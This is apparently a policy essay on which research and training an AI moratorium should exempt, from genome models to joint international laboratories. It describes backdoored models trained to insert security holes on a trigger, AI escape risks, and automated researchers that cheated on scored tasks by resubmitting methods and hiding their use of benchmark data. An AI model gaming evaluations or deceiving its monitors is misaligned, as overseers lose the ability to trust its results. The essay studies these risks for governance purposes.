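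Biological design models raise a similar concern. Evo 2's predecessor, Evo, has generated DNA sequences of up to 650,000 nucleotides, and researchers have used it to design working molecular systems such as gene-cutting CRISPR complexes. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and several of the viruses worked. Such viruses may help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Designing a virus that infects people would probably be much harder, but the experiment shows that a model with no general abilities can help design something that reproduces.

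US President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order did not prohibit training above either threshold. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

ESM3, which was trained with more than ten times the order's biological compute threshold, came out while the order was in force. Evo 2, at about 22 times the threshold, came out a month after the revocation. The order treated narrow biological data as a reason for more scrutiny, while an exemption for narrow AI would treat it as a reason for less. Both approaches can make sense because they address different dangers. A genome model is very unlikely to become a superintelligence, but it might help someone make a pathogen. A moratorium should therefore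 address the two dangers separately, so that an exemption from the compute ceiling does not also exempt a model from biosecurity rules.

Compute limits alone would do little for biosecurity. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to make the model less useful for designing them. But the weights are public, so someone could train the model further on the missing data. Training the 7-billion-parameter version on a billion nucleotides would take about 4×10^19 FLOP, less than half a percent of what anyone may use without approval under the MIRI draft. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would finish in about 45 minutes. It would take experiments to find out whether this training would restore a dangerous ability.

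Large models are harder to run, which provides some protection. *GENERator* (2025), a paper on another genome model, reports that its team couldn't run the largest version of Evo 2 on their own computers for a comparison, and that their requests to Nvidia's online service repeatedly exceeded its two-minute limit. More people can run the smaller version. Even with a sequence of a million nucleotides, it runs on eight H100s, a server that cost $250,000 to $350,000 in 2025. Few academic laboratories can afford one, but the MIRI draft leaves clusters up to twice that size uninspected.

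Controls on access would address the risk more directly. Aguirre argues for strong restrictions on the public release of powerful tools, since users can usually remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. A developer could keep a biological model's weights private, let researchers use the model through a website after checking their identities, and block requests that involve dangerous organisms. This would burden honest biologists, many of whom want to modify the model themselves, and it would come too late for Evo 2, whose weights are already public.

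Companies that make DNA to order can also check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. This check does not depend on which model produced the design or how much compute went into it. It is weaker against new designs that resemble nothing on the list, and a better biological model might produce such designs.

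## Safety and interpretability research

One purpose of a moratorium is to give safety researchers time to catch up. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the moratorium they propose, including that the alignment field has been solving problems successfully for years, so a ban that also stopped this research might never end. But some safety research involves training, and some of its results make models more capable, so a broad exemption could undo much of the ban.

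Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals people intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, for instance to detect deception. Control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it is hostile.

### What the researchers need

The table ranks these needs by how much they conflict with a moratorium, from least to most, based on the limits in the MIRI draft.

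| Need | Example | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Testing how agents behave in teams | None |
| Access to weights | Reading a model's internal calculations | None, though every copy can be stolen |
| Small training runs | Teaching a small model to resist manipulation | Little; most stay below 10^22 FLOP |
| Deliberately flawed models | Training a model to hide bad behaviour, then trying to detect it | Little compute, but the product is dangerous |
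| Post-training of the strongest existing models | Making a frontier model more honest | Depends on the method; the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP |
| Training a stronger model | Checking whether a method still works on the next generation | Direct |

Much of this research requires only inference. Anthropic, for example, compared teams of AI agents with single agents and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned. Interpretability researchers also need the weights, because customers see only a model's answers. They can download open-weight models, but access to the strongest models depends on the developer's consent, which a moratorium would not guarantee.

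Interpretability research also involves some training. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to split a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people can label. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The project used over 6×10^22 FLOP, more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Each run was far below 10^22 FLOP, so none would need approval under the MIRI draft, but the project would need it if inspectors added the runs together.

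An exemption for training deliberately flawed models should set conditions on where researchers keep the models and who can use them, rather than limit compute. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Experiments like this show whether a detection method would catch a model that was actually deceptive, and they take little compute. But a frontier model trained to deceive could do serious harm if it escaped or someone stole it.

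Post-training a frontier model may take less compute than expected. In 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to correct an early checkpoint of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions within 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's safety score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic has not published the model's size. If it had a trillion active parameters and each example was 1,000 tokens long, one pass through the examples would take 1.4×10^19 FLOP, about a seven-hundredth of what the MIRI draft lets anyone use without approval.

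Anthropic says this method is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment procedure. If that figure refers to the amount of data, the usual procedure would take about 2×10^23 FLOP on the same assumptions, twice the MIRI ceiling. The more efficient method has only been tested on ten kinds of failure, so it might not replace the usual procedure.

### Whether researchers need stronger models

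Some safety researchers think they need to work at the frontier of AI development. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, describes the company's safety work as heavily dependent on access to frontier technology. On this view, a failed pre-training run or a shortage of chips also sets back safety. MIRI does not reject all of the argument's premises.

Both sides largely agree that some failures appear only in capable models. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could do so only because they were good at hacking. Scher and colleagues also expect much harder alignment problems at advanced capability levels, but they conclude that developers should avoid those levels because humanity might not recover from a failure there.

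Another premise is that methods tested on weaker models may fail on stronger ones. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. In the August 2026 study described below, safety methods developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, frontier models are probably hundreds of times as large, and they differ in more than size. For example, a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

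It is much less clear that researchers will run out of things to learn from existing models. Amodei's September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety research stalls without new models. Under a moratorium, today's strongest models would also remain the strongest in the world, and few outsiders have studied them. The need to test methods on the strongest models is therefore a good argument for giving researchers access to closed models, but a weaker one for training new models.

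The two sides disagree most about the final premise, that **developers can manage the danger of training stronger models**. Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Scher and colleagues think the alignment field has made little progress and that even a five-year halt might not be enough.

One difficulty with MIRI's position is that no record of success during the moratorium can fully establish that lifting it is safe, because a method could work on every existing model and still fail on the first stronger one. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, since they list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions. Someone would eventually have to train a stronger model, perhaps in a shared laboratory.

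### Automating alignment research

A short moratorium might be enough if AI could do the alignment research quickly. Scher and colleagues concede that this plan could work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and the stronger systems that could solve them would be more dangerous to create. The early systems would also have to be aligned already or safe to use despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely and hard to confirm.

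*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more hopeful view of empirical work. It argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of testing, for example of ways to supervise stronger models or to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real goals. It also discusses ways to use such researchers even if they might be scheming.

The best evidence on what current models can do comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten known failures in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each failure,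 the procedure was as follows:

1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five automated researchers work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The automated researcher trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
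5. A separate program scores the result and adds it to a shared leaderboard. The researchers then try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. If a method raises a model's benchmark result from 0.4 to 0.85, it closes (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combine three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

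The automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the researchers had never seen. It reduced bad behaviour in most of the simulated conversations Chen and colleagues used as a further test.

They also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the automated methods, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the best automated result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

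For a moratorium, the amount of compute the study used may matter more than its outcome. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 research attempts, each limited to half an hour on an H200, or about 1.8×10^18 FLOP under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed. If every attempt had used its full half hour, the total would have been 2.9×10^21 FLOP, less than a third of what the MIRI draft allows in a single run without approval. The automated researchers themselves needed only inference. A moratorium could therefore permit this kind of work without any exemption for larger training runs.

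The study is a much weaker answer to MIRI's objection. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already have public benchmarks, and they acknowledge that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems where people can't reliably judge the results. Methods developed with only one benchmark did not generalise, and a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark. Anthropic also says it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The title of its own version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is more confident than these limits justify.

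An earlier experiment came closer to the problem that worries MIRI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they report that the agents outperformed human researchers. But even in this experiment, people could score the results, which may not be possible when the strong model knows more than anyone supervising it.

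The monitor found cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. Some researchers resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of benchmark data. The monitor and the researchers were all Opus 4.8, so they might share the same blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

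### How safety work can raise capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also made AI more useful. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal difficult to write as a formula. They hoped the method would help people convey complicated goals to AI.

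In 2022 OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with a similar method, came out that November and set off a wave of investment in AI.

The smaller model had not learned more facts than the larger one, but it made better use of those it had learned. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in 2023 that RLHF had sped up AI only slightly, because simpler methods such as imitating good answers worked nearly as well. Even if he is right, a review board in 2017 could not have known this.

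In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how often safety benchmarks really measure general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of subjects such as mathematics, logic and medicine, and reduced them to a single capability score for each model, which captured 70.8% of the variation between the models. They calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

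| Alignment benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, in which a model grades answers to 80 questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, in which users choose between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation among the capability benchmarks was 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues consider a correlation below 40% low. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on these two alignment benchmarks and present the result as safety progress.

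The correlations do not show that safety methods cause gains in capability. Companies that can afford large models can also afford more alignment work, which would produce a correlation even if that work had no effect on capability. Both benchmarks also mainly reward helpful answers, so they are poor measures of deception or power seeking. Ren and others later developed MASK, a 2025 benchmark that separates a model's honesty from the accuracy of its beliefs, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This suggests that researchers can measure safety separately from capability, at least in some cases. Chen and colleagues included MASK among their benchmarks.

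Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but did not reject methods that made it better. That makes sense for a company that wants a safe and useful product, but reviewers of a safety exemption under a moratorium would also have to set a limit on improvement and test abilities that the developer did not choose. They should also examine the research system, because Anthropic has published the code for its automated researchers, and someone could probably replace the safety benchmarks with mathematics problems and use the same procedure to search for better ways to train capabilities.

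### What MIRI's Article VIII restricts

Scher and colleagues restrict research because a better method can cancel out a limit on compute. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Article VIII of their draft therefore covers four kinds of research:

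- training methods that significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Research Controls division, part of the agreement's technical body, classifies each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers may continue controlled work, but their government has to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Nobody may do prohibited work, and countries may not fund, teach or publish it. The article itself does not classify the four kinds of research, and the division can change its classifications later.

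Article VIII does not mention interpretability, evaluations or alignment. Research in these areas is unrestricted because the article covers only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. Researchers therefore need no permission to begin, but their work could become restricted if a result falls within that definition. In their commentary on the article, Scher and colleagues describe a broader prohibition, which must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Taken literally, this would probably have included RLHF.

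Interpretability research has already helped make AI more efficient. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Later that year, a team led from Stanford used a test based on induction heads to find out what a less compute-intensive alternative to attention lacked, and designed an architecture, H3, to supply it. H3 led to Hyena, which led to the architecture of Evo 2, the DNA model discussed earlier.

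Suppose that, under the MIRI draft, a team studying how an existing model learned to deceive discovers that the order of the training data matters. Its finding helps to detect deception, but also lets developers reach the same capability with a third of the compute. The draft would apply as follows:

1. The project is free when it begins, because the team is only examining an existing model.
2. The discovery probably becomes restricted. The article gives no number for a "dramatic" reduction in compute, but a threefold saving is worth a year of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. A 20% saving would be worth about two and a half months, and the division might let it pass.
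3. The team reports the discovery through a secure channel, which Article IX requires each country to set up for inadvertent discoveries. The report also goes to the Research Controls division.
4. If the division classifies the work as controlled, the team can continue under monitoring. If it classifies the work as prohibited, the team has to stop and can't publish the finding.

Preventing a leak of the discovery would matter most for small clusters that nobody inspects. If the discovery cut the compute needed threefold, 10^23 FLOP would achieve what used to take 3×10^23. A leak would be less serious in monitored facilities because of the list of approved techniques.

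Secrecy would also deprive other researchers of a way to detect deception. The division could try to publish the detection method and withhold the training method, although in this example the detection method might reveal the training method. The division would also need to encourage reporting. Article IX requires penalties for restricted research but does not provide leniency for someone who makes a discovery by accident and reports it promptly, so a sensible researcher might avoid asking whether a finding makes training cheaper.

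### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic's voluntary measures of November 2026 also depend on a distinction between safety and capability research. The first measure delays pre-training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the decision.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company also assesses whether significant new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. This assessment is a voluntary counterpart to MIRI's list of approved techniques, but Anthropic approves its own techniques.

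The second measure is the 14-day wait before any new model that "advances the frontier" may help build later ones. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. Diario TI reports that safety work would be exempt from this requirement too. It also reports that Amodei presents his company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

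Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If it also finished training them 48 days apart and both counted as advancing the frontier, a 14-day wait before using each model in capability research would cover less than a third of the interval. A 60-day wait would last until after the company had trained the next model, so it would do much more to slow AI improving itself.

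A critic in the newsletter Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. According to the critic, Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could judge this, but he does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. Some of the company's projects are hard to classify. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning tasks and pre-training data to make models better aligned, but better tasks and data can also make models more capable. If a new model helps with this work during its first two weeks, the company could reasonably call the work either safety or capabilities research.

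Outsiders can't fully verify the delay either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. The critic in Tech Trenches believes the company made some real change, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, and false statements there carry legal risk. But Anthropic still decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

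Amodei does not see these measures as steps towards a moratorium. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, and because AI has great benefits and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a halt by the United States or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The MIRI draft would bind China as well as the United States, so it would address this worry if inspectors could enforce it. Amodei's other reasons would remain. Mowshowitz also says the essay does not explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

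## A joint international laboratory as the sanctioned exception

Several proposals would allow only one secure laboratory, run jointly by many governments, to train models above the ceiling on training compute. Supporters want to end the race between companies and countries without giving up on advanced AI, while critics fear that the laboratory would build the system the moratorium is meant to prevent. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946.

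### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group. Its most influential member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The consultants rejected letting states run their own nuclear plants under inspection, because the same plant can supply material for a power station or a bomb, and inspectors would have to judge its owner's intentions.

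The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report separated dangerous atomic activities from safe ones. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which are getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that material into a weapon. An international Atomic Development Authority would carry out the dangerous activities itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the production plants, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. States and companies could do the rest, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine and running small research reactors.

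This made cheating much easier to recognise. A national plant for producing plutonium would be a violation whatever its owner said it was for. A ban on all frontier training outside one laboratory has the same advantage, because inspectors who find a large training run elsewhere don't need to establish its purpose.

States could also run power reactors, but only on denatured fuel. Denaturing means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element that makes it unsuitable for bombs. Isotopes are chemically almost identical, so the mixture is hard to separate. The consultants acknowledged that a state could remove the denaturant but thought this would take complex plants and considerable skill. In April 1946 the State Department released a statement in which a group of scientists cautioned that denaturing would not always rule out a weapon.

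The assumption held up better for uranium than for plutonium. Uranium with a low share of uranium-235 can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, though modern centrifuges have made that step much easier. But in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the isotope that was supposed to make plutonium unusable in weapons.

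A close equivalent in AI is a model with public weights, because users can usually remove its safeguards. If the laboratory kept the weights and only answered users' queries, that would be like selling electricity instead of fuel.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

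The veto explains this failure at most in part, though an audience member quoted in Wood (2024), *The Narrow Path*, blames it. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to an authority in which America's friends had a majority, and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. A different voting rule probably wouldn't have persuaded Stalin to accept that. A joint AI laboratory would face the same sequencing problem. A country that stops training would want to know what will happen to its rival's existing models, and which country will give up its models first.

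### The main designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the fullest proposal for a laboratory as the exception to a moratorium. It proposes banning all other training above a compute threshold and suggests 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in the later MIRI draft. The United States and China could sponsor the consortium, and every other country would be able to join. Miotti cites the consortium in his draft treaty as a body that could oversee the moratorium.

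He is also the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that puts more steps before advanced development. Countries would first pass laws intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions, including a joint laboratory called GUARD, to keep those limits in place. The last phase covers the science needed for powerful AI under human control, such as ways to measure intelligence. An Executive Board modelled on the UN Security Council, with vetoes for its permanent members, would govern the international system.

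"CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a looser term. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several versions. One would only provide computing power for large research projects, another would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy, and a "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models. Only the frontier version clearly needs an exemption. The name also suggests more openness than such a laboratory could offer, because CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results generally available, and doing that with a frontier model's weights would be dangerous.

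A joint project is an exception only if everyone else is banned from doing the same work. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that European and other "bridge powers" pool their chips and researchers to build frontier models. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Without a ban, this project would compete with other frontier developers.

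Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a commercial precedent. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years and kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. The report leaves open whether a joint AI project is desirable. Forethought tentatively supports one in a later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty.

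| | MAGIC | A laboratory that copied CERN | Forethought's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All countries may join | States that sign its convention | The US and eight allies as founders; other countries and large companies may join |
| Voting | No rule given | One vote per state | In proportion to investment; 52% for the US |
| Security | Isolated network, staff vetting and monitoring | Mostly open research | Encrypted weights divided among the founders; kill switches |
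| Permitted research | Safer designs at existing capability, then cautious increases | Whatever its members fund | Larger training runs, eventually superintelligence |
| Release | After safety checks, beginning with narrow scientific results | Publication | By two-thirds majority |
| Benefits | Equitable shares for all members | Knowledge for everyone | Profits by investment; 10% of equity for countries in good standing |

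The founders in Forethought's plan are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan leaves out China because the United States would probably not accept it as a founder, and leaves out Taiwan so that China might join later.

### A laboratory for safety research or for stronger models

These designs differ most in what the laboratory may build. *Taking control* (2023) describes MAGIC as a unified safety project that would study how to control powerful AI. The laboratory proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would first try to match the capabilities of existing models with provably safe designs. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. Otherwise it would stop and wait for new evidence.

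Forethought's proposal is closer to a government-backed monopoly than to an exception from a moratorium. It would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought admits that this would speed up AI development, but accepts it because developers would gain more control, including the ability to stop. Its draft treaty requires members to get approval only for training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold.

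A laboratory confined to safety research could study the strongest existing models and modify them, but could not pre-train a stronger one. It might need an exemption for post-training above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP. The governments would have to test its models regularly, since safety methods can also make a model more useful. A simple rule would be that no model may have greater general ability after an experiment than the strongest model had at the start of the moratorium.

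This kind of laboratory also depends on companies' cooperation. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to start with models at the level of GPT-4, which was the frontier in 2023. A laboratory that did the same at the end of 2026 would be studying models far weaker than the ones companies already sell. Governments would have to make companies provide the weights of their current models, or at least let the laboratory's researchers work on those models under supervision.

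### Less reason to cheat

Countries race partly because each fears what the other would do with a lead. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the United States and China would probably both be better off if they obtained transformative AI at the same time, since this would preserve the balance of power. It proposes that they jointly set up and run the world's best AI laboratory. Rivals have worked together on expensive technology before. *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU all belong to ITER, a nuclear fusion project.

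This argument works only if a country's share in the project is worth more than its chance of winning alone. Under Forethought's plan, countries in good standing share 10% of the equity, half split equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% from the equal half. China has between a sixth and a fifth of the world's people, so its total would be about 0.9%, compared with 52% for the United States. China could invest to get more, and would also get access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. But a government that believed it could catch up alone would probably want better terms.

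In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a US-led partnership that starts with a pilot, grows, absorbs the remaining projects and only then makes agreements with adversaries. Until that last stage, an adversary would see a larger and better-funded rival, which gives it more reason to race. A bilateral laboratory avoids this problem but is much harder to start.

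### Shared knowledge and a slower path

A joint laboratory could let researchers learn from failures that companies now keep to themselves. Another argument comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants, who thought a body that only policed others would not attract good scientists, and that inspectors would miss new routes to a bomb unless their organisation understood the technology as well as anyone. Researchers who train frontier models would likewise know which new methods make a compute limit obsolete.

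The laboratory could not share all of its research freely, however. One way to make a model safer is to shrink the network whose workings nobody understands and move more of the system into parts that people can check, while keeping the same ability. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that outsiders could apply the same technique to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. They therefore want the laboratory to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, so members would share its products more freely than its methods.

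Supporters also expect the laboratory to be more careful because it has no competitors. A company that pauses falls behind its rivals, whereas a monopoly can stop for months without weakening its position much. Forethought thinks even a few months could be very valuable once AI starts to improve itself quickly. This benefit would disappear if the ban on other projects failed, and it would shrink if the members disagreed about whether to stop.

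### Building the system that the moratorium fears

If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, moving the work to an international site doesn't solve the problem. Asked about running AI experiments in secure environments, Wood warned that some AIs may be able to escape any confinement, by technical means or by manipulating people. He would forbid certain experiments altogether until their safety was clear.

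Hausenloy and colleagues reply with their staged programme, in which safety has to come before each increase in capability. How much this constrains the laboratory depends on what "provably safe" means. Given the current limits of mathematical proofs, a strict reading would keep the laboratory at its first stage for years, making it a safety laboratory in practice. A looser reading would leave the decision to the judgement of managers who would have spent years and a great deal of money on the next model, and whose governments would be waiting for the benefits.

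Sharing a joint laboratory's profits with its members could add to the pressure to hurry. In Forethought's plan, members invest in the project and earn a share of its profits, so those voting on a profitable model would lose money by delaying it. A reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell stock and subscriptions, which would create the same incentive. Members would have less reason to hurry if they funded the laboratory through fixed contributions, as CERN's members do.

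### Who would control the laboratory

A single authorised project could give whoever controls it enormous power over everyone else. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a halt but say that centralised control of computing power creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. Designers of joint projects mainly respond to this concern by dividing control among the members.

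Intelsat shows how a dominant country can accept some limits. The United States began with about 60% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%, which meant some European support. For a few of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously. The first agreement was temporary, and its replacement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

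In Forethought's plan for AI, the United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. But the draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out the second condition, and the first could turn out to be weak. Companies may buy shares but can't vote. If they bought all of the 23% on offer, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have

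52 / (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

of the votes, enough to make major decisions alone.

The list of major decisions also omits training a more capable model, although it includes deploying a model and releasing its weights. The members would first have to agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds majority, but within that policy the United States could apparently decide by itself to start the next training run. For a laboratory that operates as an exception to a moratorium, starting a training run is the decision that most needs the consent of others.

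Votes also mean little if one country can seize the data centres, and Forethought's plan would put half of the chips on American soil. To guard against this, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would take two-thirds of the founders. This would protect stored weights quite well, but a model has to be decrypted to run, so a host that seized a working data centre might still obtain the weights unless the chips themselves kept them secret. Forethought proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible.

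*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* goes further and would give every participating country, as well as the joint organisation, significant means to monitor and halt dangerous work. This would make a secret takeover harder, but it would also let a government stop the project for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute. Needless stops seem a better risk than a training run that only the people running it can stop, because the laboratory would be working near the limit of what anyone understands.

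The laboratory should not also police the moratorium. *Taking control* would have MAGIC both build frontier models and prevent illegal development elsewhere, so it would be policing its potential competitors. It could exaggerate outside threats to justify its own next model. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* lists a separate council, scientific commission, monitoring agency, laboratory and process for settling disputes. That arrangement would let inspectors examine the laboratory as they would any other data centre.

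### Theft and defection

The only laboratory allowed to train frontier models would be an obvious target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues want it cut off from the internet, with biometric locks, background checks and separate teams that each know only part of the work. As evidence that secrecy is possible, they point out that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, secret even though some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the project is at least as good an example of secrecy failing, because Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was a close copy.

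High-containment biology laboratories are another model. PYMNTS, a trade publication, summarises a paper that uses them as a precedent for governing a joint AI laboratory. But Wood notes that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks. A stolen AI model could also do more damage than many stolen documents, because a thief with enough chips could run it immediately.

One well-guarded site may still be safer than several companies with weaker security, and governments can provide better protection than companies. But more member countries mean more people with access. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore let many countries take part in the moratorium and its benefits but admit only a small, vetted group to the sensitive research. That is sensible, but countries outside the group would have to trust the others' account of what happened inside.

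Even perfect control of the files wouldn't stop people from leaving with what they know. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company owned by British, Dutch and German partners. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme. Hausenloy and colleagues propose secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and a ban on similar work after staff leave, but a country that wanted a defector's help would ignore both.

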